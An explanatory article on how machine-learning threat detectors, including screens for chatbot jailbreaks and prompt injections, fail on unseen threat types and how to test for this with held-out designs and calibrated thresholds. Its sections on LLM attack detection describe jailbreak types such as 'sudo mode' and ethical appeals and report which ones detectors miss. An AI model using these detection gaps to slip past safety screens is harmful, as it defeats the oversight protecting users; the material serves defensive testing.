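# How AI threat detectors fail on threat types absent from their training data, and how to test for it

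## What happens when a detector meets a threat it was not trained on

An AI threat detector is a machine-learning model that scores how dangerous each incoming item looks, together with a rule that turns the score into an alert. Security teams run these detectors on network traffic and program files. Media platforms use them to look for synthetic images and video, chatbot developers to screen user prompts, and airports to search X-ray images of luggage. Developers build most of these detectors by collecting examples of known threats and harmless items, then training a model to tell them apart.

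Threats keep changing after a detector is trained, as criminals write new families of malicious software (malware) and companies release new image generators. A threat type is a family of threats that share a method or purpose, such as port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open network connections. A threat type is unseen by a detector if the detector's training data contain no examples of it. Good results on known types are weak evidence of good results on unseen ones, so testers have to measure the two separately.

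### From item to alert

One example is intrusion detection, the search for attacks in network traffic. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four models on a public collection of recorded traffic. Each item is a flow, a record of one exchange between two machines, described by 82 numbers such as packet counts, sizes and timings. The model turns those numbers into a score, s(x), that is higher the more the flow looks like an attack. The detector raises an alert if the score exceeds the alert threshold, t, and otherwise lets the flow pass.

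Zaro set each model's alert threshold, t, at the 99th percentile of its scores on harmless flows that had not been used to fit it, so that about 1% of harmless traffic would raise an alert. That 1% is the alert budget, the false-positive rate that the people responding to alerts can handle. Because attacks aren't used to set the threshold, a new threat type can appear without changing the number of false alarms.

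Every item falls into one of four cells. The counts below come from a test in which Zaro trained XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, on data with all port scans removed, then tested it on 2,309 port-scan flows. The counts are calculated from the detection rate of 9.7% and the 1% target for false positives on 40,000 harmless flows.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hit (about 224) | Miss (about 2,085) |
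| Harmless item | False alarm (about 400) | Correct pass (about 39,600) |

The detection rate, also known as the true-positive rate or recall, is the share of threats that raise an alert:

detection rate = hits / (hits + misses) = P(s(x) > t, given that x is a threat)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise one:

false-positive rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes) = P(s(x) > t, given that x is harmless)

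A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random threat scores higher than a random harmless item, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(s(threat) > s(harmless item))

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every threat scores higher than every harmless item. The formula does not include the threshold t, so AUROC can make a detector look better than it is at the threshold it uses. For example, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on the port scans in the table.

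### Four fates of an unseen threat

When a flow of an unseen type arrives, the detector computes the same 82 numbers and the same kind of score as for any other flow, then compares the score with t. An ordinary detector doesn't check whether the flow resembles anything in the training data. The result depends largely on what the new threat looks like.

A detector may still raise an alert for a threat it was not trained on, but under a known label. When Zaro removed distributed denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic from many machines) from the training data, all four models still caught nearly all of them. Zaro suggests this may be because their traffic volumes resemble those of ordinary denial-of-service floods, which remained in the training data. A detector that names attack types would presumably have labeled them as ordinary denial-of-service attacks. The wrong label can lead to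 the wrong response, but the alert still gives someone a reason to investigate.

The item may instead be sent to a person or a second system as unfamiliar, which is called a referral. A referral requires an extra component that produces a warning signal, which is an output, other than an alert, that marks the detector's verdict as possibly unreliable. *FARM* (Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón, 2026) describes such a component for Windows malware. A neural network places each file at a point in a 32-dimensional space, after being trained to put files of the same family close together and files of different families far apart. The system then finds the clusters that known families form and draws a boundary around each. It treats a file outside every boundary as unfamiliar and puts it in a buffer for further analysis. After training on eight families, the system flagged 84% of 4,000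 files from eight other families, including all 500 files from the imali family. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a design for sorting suspected malware by its traces in computer memory, likewise treats a lack of strong evidence for any known family as a reason to send a sample to an analyst.

Without such a component, a detector can let a threat through with low confidence, and nobody sees that the confidence was low. The XGBoost port scans are close to this case. An AUROC of 0.949 means that a random port scan outscored a random harmless flow about 19 times in 20, yet nine in ten port scans stayed below the threshold because the oddest 1% of harmless flows scored higher still. Unless someone has written a rule for scores that are high but below the threshold, the operator receives no sign that these port scans looked unusual.

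Finally, an unfamiliar threat can pass with high confidence. Many classifiers end in a softmax, a function that converts raw outputs into scores that add up to one across the labels the model knows. There is no score for "none of these", so an unfamiliar item can still get a score close to one for a wrong label. For this reason, Guldemir and colleagues measure distances to known families instead of relying on such scores. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) reports an example from bird recognition, in which one classifier accepted 16% of birds from unknown species as members of a known one. Among the unknown birds to which it had assigned a confidence of at least 0.9, it accepted 44%. Referring low-confidence cases to a person would not catch these high-confidence errors.

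Whether the detector passes a threat as harmless with low or high confidence, the result is a silent miss: the threat gets through with neither an alert nor a warning signal. A developer could use low confidence scores to trigger a warning, but that warning would not catch the high-confidence misses.

Resemblance to known malware can also suppress the warning that a file is unfamiliar while making a threat alert more likely. *FARM* flagged as new only 98 of 500 files from a family named vobfus and accepted the other 402 as known families. Vobfus often installs malware from two families that were in the training set, fareit and zbot, and Guldemir and colleagues suspected that this overlap made it look familiar. When they retrained with only one of the two, vobfus moved next to whichever remained; when they removed both, it formed its own cluster. *FARM* sorts malware into families and every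 file in the test was malicious, so the 402 files were given the wrong family name rather than passed as harmless. In a detector that separates malware from harmless files, the same resemblance would probably have helped, because a file that looks like known malware tends to score high. Resemblance to harmless items is more dangerous, because it lowers the threat score and can also make the item look familiar. This is consistent with *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021), which found that the sophisticated attacks with low detection rates when unseen had features distributed quite differently from those of the other attacks.

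The results so far concern supervised detectors, which learn from labelled threats. An anomaly detector learns only what normal activity looks like and scores each item by its distance from that. Every threat type is therefore new to it, and none should be especially hard to detect for that reason. However, a lot of normal activity is unusual but harmless. Zaro trained two anomaly detectors on harmless flows alone. One was an isolation forest, which scores a flow by how easily random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The other was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds each flow and scores it by the rebuilding error. With the same 1% alert budget, the isolation forest caught an average of 10.5% of attack flows across six families and the autoencoder caught 4.6%, although their average AUROCs were about 0.88 and 0.90. Port scans were the exception, with the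 isolation forest catching 61% of them. A random forest, a supervised model that averages many decision trees, caught an average of 76.2% when each family in turn was missing from its training data. These results suggest that leaving threats out of training does not by itself make a detector good at catching new ones.

### How much detection is lost, and whether anyone is told

Whether a detector "degrades gracefully" on new threats depends on how much detection is lost and whether the loss produces a signal that someone can act on. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make the same distinction for image classifiers. Developers can prevent failures by making the classifier more robust, and they can detect the remaining failures by scoring the confidence of each prediction. The researchers argue that the two should be judged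 together, because a change that improves the warnings can also make the classifier worse.

The answers can combine in four ways.

| | Loss signalled | Loss not signalled |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | *FARM* on later files of the known family parite: 3 wrong names in 500, all 3 flagged | XGBoost on unseen denial-of-service floods: 98% caught, the rest passed without a warning |
| Large loss | *FARM* on the unseen family imali: no correct name available, all 500 files flagged | FT-Transformer on unseen denial-of-service floods: 4% caught, the rest passed without a warning |

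The two entries on the right come from the same study and use the same missing attack family and alert budget. They differ only in the model. The FT-Transformer is a neural network for tabular data. Both models caught at least 99.9% of attacks from known families, so they would have scored about the same on a conventional test.

The entries on the left need more careful interpretation. They cover the naming of malware families because Zaro's detectors had no warning signal. The parite files are also newer variants of a family in the training data, which makes them an easier case than a new type. To catch its 3 errors on parite files, *FARM* also flagged 34 that it would have named correctly.

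Graceful degradation is a loss that is either limited or signalled well enough for a fallback to take over. Silent failure is a loss that consists mostly of silent misses, so nobody has a reason to act. A small loss without a signal satisfies both definitions. For example, XGBoost silently missed roughly 100 of 5,000 denial-of-service flows. Whether such a loss counts as limited depends on how much damage a single miss can do. In a flood, these misses hardly matter because the thousands of flows that raised alerts reveal the attack. If the items were email attachments and one was enough to infect a company, missing the same 2% could be intolerable.

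Detectors of manipulated media offer a starker example of accuracy dropping sharply without warning. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) tested six existing detectors, without retraining them, on 1,000 real images and 1,000 synthetic ones from five image generators. Five detectors each recognised between 1 and 86 of the synthetic images, and the sixth recognised 736. The researchers describe a strong bias towards labelling unfamiliar material as real. A user can't tell from the verdict "real" whether the detector had grounds for it or only failed to find the traces it learned to look for.

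### Terms from dependable computing

Engineers had terms for most of this long before machine-learning detectors were common. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out a vocabulary that a joint committee of computing societies had begun to work on in 1980. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. It is signalled if the system detects the loss and emits a warning, and unsignalled otherwise. A system that has lost some of its functions may continue in a degraded mode, ranging from a minor reduction in service to emergency service or a safe shutdown. The signal is part of the definition, in which the system "signals a degraded mode of service to the user(s)".

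Avižienis and colleagues use "false alarm" to mean a warning that the system itself has lost a function when it has not. For people who work on detectors, it means an alert about a harmless item. A detector that can warn of its own loss of function can produce both kinds, so a tester has to count them separately.

The term "silent failure" is also confusing because it has two meanings. In the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, it is a halt in which the system delivers no service at all, and a fail-silent system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only of that kind. Designers want this behaviour because a stopped system gives no wrong answers, and the systems around it can detect the missing messages. If a fail-silent virus scanner failed, it would return no verdicts, and a well-configured mail server would hold the mail. But a threat detector that is said to fail silently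 keeps returning verdicts on time and in the proper format, and they are wrong. In the taxonomy, that would be an unsignalled content failure.

Machine-learning researchers use "silent failure" differently. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) define it as a wrong prediction with a high confidence score. This definition assumes that someone acts on low scores, for instance a doctor who looks at the image again. If nobody reads the scores, an error with a low score also goes unnoticed.

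### Why a silent miss is the worse error to have

When a detector raises a false alarm, an analyst has to open it, find that the file is harmless and close it. If this happens too often, the team complains and somebody adjusts the threshold. A silent miss alerts no one, so it prompts no such correction. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain that image classifiers in service accept confident predictions automatically, so confident errors pass through unchecked. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* makes the same point about screening systems that escalate uncertain cases and let confident ones through.

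A team that runs a detector can investigate its alerts to sort hits from false alarms, but it knows only the total number of items that passed. That is enough to estimate the false-positive rate, because threats are usually rare and nearly everything that passed was harmless, but not to calculate the detection rate, which depends on how many threats the detector missed. In the port-scan example, the team would have 624 alerts to investigate, 224 of them genuine, and 41,685 flows that passed, with nothing to mark the 2,085 port scans among them.

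A detector can miss almost every threat without its alerts revealing a problem. UFD, one of the detectors that Hashmi and colleagues tested, wrongly flagged 26 of the 1,000 real images, a rate that few users would complain about, but caught only one of the 1,000 synthetic images. The researchers could see the misses only because they already knew which images were synthetic.

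## Choosing what to leave out of training

Testers rarely have new threats to test with, so they use known ones as stand-ins. In a held-out test, the tester removes part of the data, trains the detector on the rest and uses the removed part only for evaluation. The meaning of the result depends on what the tester removes. A detector that detects the latest version of a familiar virus may still miss an unfamiliar type of attack, such as a port scan. If a test changes several things at once, it can't show which one caused a miss.

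### Kinds of novelty

One kind of novelty is a threat type absent from the training data, such as the port scans in Zaro's test. Another is a variant, a new version of a type that the training data contain, such as the later parite files in the *FARM* test. A third is an evasive attack, a known threat that someone has altered to get past a detector, for instance by spacing out its traffic. Ordinary activity can also change while the threats stay the same, for example when an office installs new software or a chatbot attracts users who ask different questions.

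Evasive attacks and new threat types need separate tests. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) advises testers to assume an attacker who targets the detector and searches for its weaknesses. That assumption is right for evasive attacks, but someone who invents a new threat type may know nothing about the detector. Zaro found that robustness to altered attacks did not predict detection of new families.

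A change in ordinary activity mainly causes false alarms. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests JailDAM, a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an AI model ignore its safety rules. JailDAM learns only from harmless prompts and treats departures from them as attacks. When the researchers added harmless prompts from unfamiliar sources, such as questions about medical images, the detection rate fell from 97.6% to 94.5%, and precision, the share of alerts that are genuine, fell from 94.9% to 56.9%. Adding harmless items to a test can lower precision even if the detector sorts them as well as before. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mix of items, also fell, from 0.91 to 0.71, because JailDAM was mistaking unfamiliar harmless prompts for attacks.

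The term "zero-day" blurs these distinctions. In the security industry, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about. Machine-learning researchers often use the term for any attack type missing from the training data. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) compared the two meanings against 937 recorded zero-day vulnerabilities. They also examined 42 recent incidents more closely and concluded that the flaws were new but the attackers' behaviour was mostly familiar.

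Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in 2021. An attacker could send a server text that made the library look up an outside address, then load and run code from it. Attackers had long tried to run their own code on other people's servers, and only this method was new. The flaw had been present in affected systems for more than eight years.

Whether Log4Shell counts as unseen therefore depends on what the detector observes. The attack might look much like older ones in the training data to a detector that monitors what a server does after a break-in, but it could be new to one that inspects incoming requests. Jibunoh and colleagues tested no detectors, and the two larger collections they used include only exploited software vulnerabilities, so it is unsurprising that every record involved one. Their warning about terminology still holds.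 Withholding port scans from training tests how a detector handles unfamiliar behaviour, but a good result is weak evidence that it would catch the use of an undisclosed flaw.

Before training, a tester should write down which attacks count as unseen. The definition should be based on the attack's method, purpose or code, and should specify how broad a category is left out. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreak prompts into patterns within broader groups. Its privilege escalation group has three similar patterns, including "sudo mode", in which the prompt claims administrator rights over the model. Leaving out only sudo mode tests whether the detector can recognise a new pattern from a familiar group. Leaving out the whole group is a harder test, so the tester should label the two results differently.

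### What each held-out design isolates

To leave out one threat family, the tester deletes every example of it from the training and tuning data, retrains the detector from scratch, and measures how much of that family the detector catches. The tester then restores the family and repeats the process with the next one. Because the harmless items, the recording equipment and the period stay the same, this design comes closest to isolating the effect of having no training examples.

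Leaving out a whole family still has confounds. Deleting a large family also shrinks the training set, and close relatives of that family may remain in it. Some families are hard to detect even with thousands of training examples, so for comparison the tester also needs to measure the detection rate on the same items when the family is in training.

**Leaving out one dataset** means training the detector on all the datasets but one and testing it on that one. This tests whether the detector learned features that threats share or features peculiar to its training datasets. But datasets differ in their authors, formats, labelling rules and harmless items as well as their attacks, so a poor result could mean that the attack was unfamiliar or only that the formatting was.

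A tester can leave out one period by training the detector on everything before a cut-off date and testing it on what came later. This resembles deployment more than the other designs do, and it prevents what Arp and colleagues call temporal snooping, in which a random split lets a detector train on data from the future. But the later period mixes new types, new variants and changes in ordinary traffic, so the tester has to mark which families first appeared after the cut-off and report results on them separately.

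Labels also arrive late. Jibunoh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which zero-day vulnerabilities went undetected for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Traffic from before the cut-off that is labelled harmless may therefore contain attacks that nobody had recognised, and a detector trained on it would learn to let them through.

A tester can leave out one network by training the detector on traffic from some sites and testing it on traffic from another. This exposes reliance on features peculiar to the training sites. Arp and colleagues give an example in which most attacks in a dataset come from one region of the network, and the detector learns that region's address range instead of the attacks.

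A second network also has different ordinary traffic and often different measuring tools. Hossain, Turja and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System*, combined two collections of traffic from internet-connected devices. One had more than 80 features, but only about 20 of them matched features in the other. In a test on such data, part of any drop in detection could come from discarding the unmatched features. A tester can separate the effect of the network from that of the threat by measuring detection rates for a known family and an unseen family on both networks.

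**Testers can commission new attacks.** They freeze the detector, then ask specialists to write attacks of a type absent from its training data. This is the only design that rules out earlier exposure altogether, provided the specialists don't copy published material. But the sample is usually small, and the result depends on the specialists' skill and imagination. The specialists should also write harmless items in the same format, or the detector could pick out the attacks by their style.

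The tester must also decide whether the writers can see the detector's verdicts. If they can, they will revise their drafts until one gets past the detector, and the test will measure evasion.

### A test across 18 datasets

The most detailed use of the leave-one-dataset-out design concerns attacks on chatbots and AI agents. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, direct requests for harmful content, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads. The harmless prompts include ordinary questions and emails from the Enron corpus.

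The detector reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin recorded 4,096 of these numbers at the end of each prompt. A logistic regression then learned a weight for each number and turned the weighted sum into a probability that the prompt was malicious.

Fomin evaluated this detector in two ways. In five-fold cross-validation, he shuffled all the prompts together, split them into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four, so every dataset contributed to both training and testing. In the held-out test, he trained on all the datasets except one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. He merged one small dataset into another that used the same password game, which left 17 rounds of this test.

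| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four models' scores differed by at most 0.003 in cross-validation and by up to 0.09 in the held-out test. Results on individual datasets varied much more. With Llama-3.1-8B and a threshold of 0.5, the detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of injections planted in the output of software tools, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B. In a partial run on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, the InjecAgent rate was 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on which layer supplied the activations. A good held-out result with one language model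 therefore does not reliably predict the result with another.

The held-out AUROC pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Some of the gap may therefore come from scores that don't share a scale, rather than from worse ranking. Fomin also chose the layers for the Gemma and Qwen models by their held-out accuracy, which would tend to inflate their held-out results and make the gap look smaller. Neither detail accounts for the drops on individual datasets. On jayavibhav, a mixed collection of attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test portion when the rest of the dataset was in training and 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out.

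### How a detector can learn the source instead of the threat

Of the 17 datasets, 11 were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A classifier can label prompts from those 11 correctly by recognising which dataset they came from, without having learned anything about attacks. To check how easy the sources were to recognise, Fomin trained a second classifier to name each prompt's dataset. It was right for 96.6% of prompts, against 5.6% by chance. Recognising the source improves cross-validation scores because every test prompt comes from a dataset seen in training, but it helps little with prompts from a new source.

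Arp and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with Android malware. They trained DREBIN, a well-known classifier, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. They then repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from Google Play. The detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, but overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because most of the apps were harmless. DREBIN had partly learned to tell the stores apart, as one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless was the web address of Google's store.

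For the prompt detector, the causal story is less certain. Fomin looked for shortcuts, features whose value depends on particular datasets. He used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a much larger set of features, most of them inactive for any one prompt. He then compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out each dataset in turn:

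retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all left-out datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. For Llama-3.1-8B, these made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%). The share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

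Removing the 14 shortcuts did not close the gap and changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin also tried removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Average held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more, rising 21.4 points on one set of email injections and falling 34.4 points on InjecAgent. This suggests that information about a prompt's source partly overlaps with information about its danger, so that a developer can't simply delete one and keep the other.

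Fomin tried seven fixes in all, and their effects on held-out accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. He does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and some evidence suggests that source recognition doesn't fully explain it. The gap was still 12.5 points across five datasets that each mixed malicious and harmless prompts, where knowing the source doesn't reveal the answer.

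### Relatives in the training data

How well a detector catches an unseen type of threat depends heavily on whether its training data contain something similar. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with BERT, a 2018 language model that they trained to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. With examples of every jailbreak type in training, it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks. They then left out one type at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the type left out.

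| Jailbreak type left out | Detection rate | Relatives left in training |
|---|---|---|
| Superior model | 100% | Two other privilege-escalation types |
| Sudo mode | 100% | Two other privilege-escalation types |
| Simulate jailbreaking | 96% | Two other privilege-escalation types |
| Character role-play | 96% | Other kinds of pretending |
| Ethical appeal | 92% | None in its group |

Ethical appeals, which give the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, were the most distinct type, and their detection rate fell the most. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the more distinct a type is, the less likely the detector is to catch it.

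That conclusion is based on only five types, and the labels were rough. The labelled set contained only 10 ethical appeals. A model with an accuracy of just over 80% assigned types to the remaining jailbreaks, so some ethical appeals may have stayed in training under another label. The researchers also added reworded copies of prompts, made by translating them into Spanish and back and by swapping in synonyms. If the labelling model assigned two copies of one prompt to different types, the detector could have trained on a near-duplicate of a test item. Both problems would make the types look easier to catch than they are.

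Deliberately leaving out related datasets together gives stronger evidence. Fomin did this in a variation on his main test, using AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. The detector caught 71.1% of the prompts when he left out only one of them, and 44.6% when he left out both. The two datasets lie close together in the model's activations, which probably explains why training on one helped so much with detecting the other.

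For other groups, leaving the whole category out of training barely changed detection, which went from 70.8% to 69.8% for jailbreaks and from 62.3% to 61.6% for indirect injections. Detection of one dataset of email injections improved by 9.9 points when the data thought to be related to it was removed. Two threats with the same label may have little in common that affects detection, so a tester can't tell from the names alone which threats are related. To find out, the tester has to remove the threat that seems related and measure detection again.

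### Errors that make unseen threats look easy

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found data snooping at least partly present in 73% of them. Data snooping means using information in training that wouldn't be available in practice. Their list of ten pitfalls is still a standard reference, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading it before designing an experiment. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) did a similar review for large language models in *Chasing Shadows*. They checked 72 papers for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper.

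**Duplicates** are the simplest form of leakage. An attack tool can generate thousands of nearly identical network flows, and a random split will put copies in both the training and test data. Leaving out a whole family prevents this only if no copy has another label. Duplicates can also appear across datasets. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. When he left one harmless dataset out of training, copies of some of its prompts remained in the others. He expects removing these copies to widen the gap.

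**Sibling types** leak less obviously, as the two collections of harmful requests showed. Very few examples can be enough. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* tests detectors on attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation. Two detectors failed to catch these attacks with no examples in training, but improved dramatically after 5 to 10. Developers can therefore update a detector quickly, but a handful of mislabelled items can also turn a tester's unseen type into a known one.

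**Pretraining** can expose a model to the threat before the tester splits the data. Many detectors now start from a foundation model, a large model that a company has trained on a vast amount of text, often without disclosing which text. The tester can remove a jailbreak type from the detector's own training data, but not from the foundation model's. Evertz and colleagues treat leakage as likely if the test data were public before the foundation model's training cut-off, so applying their rule requires only two dates. By that rule, leakage was fairly unlikely in Hawkins and colleagues' test, because BERT predates jailbreak prompts for chatbots. Leakage is more likely in Fomin's test, because all his datasets were public and some of the language models may have trained on them.

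Leakage can have a large effect. When Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test data to the data used to adapt a model, its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. The gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

**Tuning on the held-out items** defeats the purpose of holding them out. Arp and colleagues warn against choosing settings or thresholds by their results on test data. They also found that researchers often compute word weights or other statistics over the whole dataset before splitting it. In a test on unseen threats, those statistics would reflect the supposedly unknown threat. The tester should therefore set the held-out family aside before any preprocessing.

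**Circular labels** arise when researchers use the detector's own measurements to decide which items count as new. For example, Hossain and colleagues built a system that measures the distance between items of unusual traffic from two datasets, then uses the most distant ones to train a software agent that responds to attacks. For the evaluation, they labelled an item "zero-day" if its distance was at or above the 80th percentile. They report that the system detected 93.94% of zero-day attacks.

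That figure mostly describes how well the agent agrees with the distance measure. If the percentile comes from the items under test, a fifth of them will count as zero-day even when none is new. A new attack that resembles known traffic will not count as zero-day, so missing it can't lower the score. The paper states that some attack classes were withheld for testing, but the zero-day labels come from the distance measure.

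The distance itself may also be unreliable. Hossain and colleagues compared three measures, all with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.505, no better than chance. They blame the imbalance between attacks and harmless traffic, but AUROC doesn't depend on that ratio. They could have avoided the circularity by taking the labels from the attack classes they had withheld.

### Six families, six training runs

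Suppose a tester has recordings from one network with 100,000 harmless flows and 5,000 flows from each of six attack families. The tester first replaces any duplicates with distinct flows so that the families stay equal in size. The tester then puts 4,000 flows from each family into a training pool and 1,000 into a test set, keeping all flows from one attack session together. Of the harmless flows, 60,000 are for training, 20,000 for setting the threshold and 20,000 for testing.

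The tester then trains the detector six times, leaving out a different family each time.

| Run | Left out of training | Closest relative still in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Port scans | None obvious |
| 2 | Denial-of-service floods from one machine | Floods from many machines |
| 3 | Denial-of-service floods from many machines | Floods from one machine |
| 4 | Password guessing | Web attacks, if they target login pages |
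| 5 | Attacks on web applications | Password guessing, if it targets login pages |
| 6 | Traffic from hijacked machines to their controller | Floods from many machines, if the same machines sent them |

Every run trains on 20,000 attack flows, 4,000 from each of the five remaining families, and the same 60,000 harmless flows. The size of the training set therefore can't explain a difference between runs. Each run starts from an untrained model with the same settings. Each also gets its own threshold, set to the same alert budget using the 20,000 harmless flows reserved for that purpose.

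The tester scores all six attack test sets with all six models, which gives 36 detection rates. Six of them are for unseen families and 30 for known ones. Each family then has its own comparison:

loss for a family = average detection rate in the five runs that trained on it − detection rate in the run that left it out

If the five models trained on port scans catch 99% of them on average and the model from run 1 catches 10%, the loss is 89 percentage points. If all six models catch about 40%, port scans are hard to detect, and leaving them out of training makes little difference.

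The team would normally train the model it deploys on all six families, so it will not deploy any of these six models. The runs estimate how well a detector trained the same way would detect a seventh family, assuming that family differs from the six about as much as each of them differs from the other five.

Suppose run 3 catches 97% of floods from many machines, against 99% when they are in training. The loss may be small only because single-machine floods stayed in the training data. To check, the tester can train a seventh model without either kind of flood, on 16,000 attack flows from the other four families. The tester should also repeat run 3 with 16,000 attack flows, including single-machine floods, so that both models train on the same number of attack flows.

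## Setting the threshold and choosing the measure

Each of the six runs produces scores, and the detection rate depends on the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Any detector catches everything if the threshold is low enough, so two detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. Testers therefore choose an alert budget first and derive the threshold from it.

### A threshold from harmless items alone

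The tester takes a set of harmless items that played no part in training, known as the calibration set, and scores them with the finished model. The threshold is a quantile of those scores:

t = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

Here C is the calibration set, α is the alert budget, and Q₁₋α is the score that a fraction 1 − α of the calibration items don't exceed. With 20,000 harmless flows and a 1% budget, the tester sets t to the 201st-highest score, which leaves 200 flows above it.

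The tester must set the threshold t without using examples of the unseen threat type, because an operator facing a new threat has none. Suppose t is 0.50 and the held-out port scans all score about 0.40. A tester who lowers t to 0.39 will report that the detector catches port scans, but the next new type may score 0.30, and nobody will know to lower t again.

The threshold also has to be set without using the harmless items in the test set. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, found that earlier malware studies had either set the threshold on the test set or not explained how they set it. Setting it on the test set makes the false-positive rate match the target exactly, which never happens in service. When they set thresholds on separate data instead, the detection rate at a given false-positive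 rate changed by more than 30% in relative terms for some models.

When a threshold is set on separate data, the realised false-positive rate differs from the target partly by chance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the realised rate when calibration items and later harmless items come from the same source. The standard deviation, as a fraction of the target, is roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration items and α is the target rate. With 20,000 items and a 1% target, the realised rate will fall between about 0.87% and 1.14% in 95% of cases. With 1,000 items, the range is about 0.5% to 1.7%.

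Measuring the detection rate at a lower false-positive rate takes much more test data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a reported detection rate is unlikely to be accurate if the size of the test set times the false-positive rate is below 100. The six-family design has 20,000 harmless test flows, so it meets that minimum at a false-positive rate of 1%, with 200 expected false alarms, but not at 0.1%, with 20.

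The calibration set also has to be free of threats. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines what happens when this usual assumption is false. If 100 of the 20,000 "harmless" flows were unrecognised attacks, and all scored near the top, they would make up half of the 200 flows above the threshold. The threshold would then be too high, the true false-positive rate would be about 0.5%, and the detector would miss threats it could have caught within the false-positive budget.

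Even perfect calibration controls only false alarms. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves an upper limit on the realised false-positive rate of a threshold set this way, but notes that this does not limit how many threats get through.

### From a percentage to a day's work

An organisation typically sets its alert budget so that its experts can analyse every alert, according to *Transferable Cost-Aware Security Policy Implementation for Malware Detection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). At one million harmless items a day, a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false alerts and a 0.1% rate produces 1,000. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the 1% rate requires more than 100 eight-hour shifts a day and the 0.1% rate about ten.

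The share of alerts that are genuine also matters. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation with one security officer. He assumed that each day it produced a million log records and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million were evidence of an attack. The table applies his assumptions to a detector that catches 70% of those 20 records.

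| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Genuine alerts a day | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 14 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 14 | 12% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 14 | 58% |

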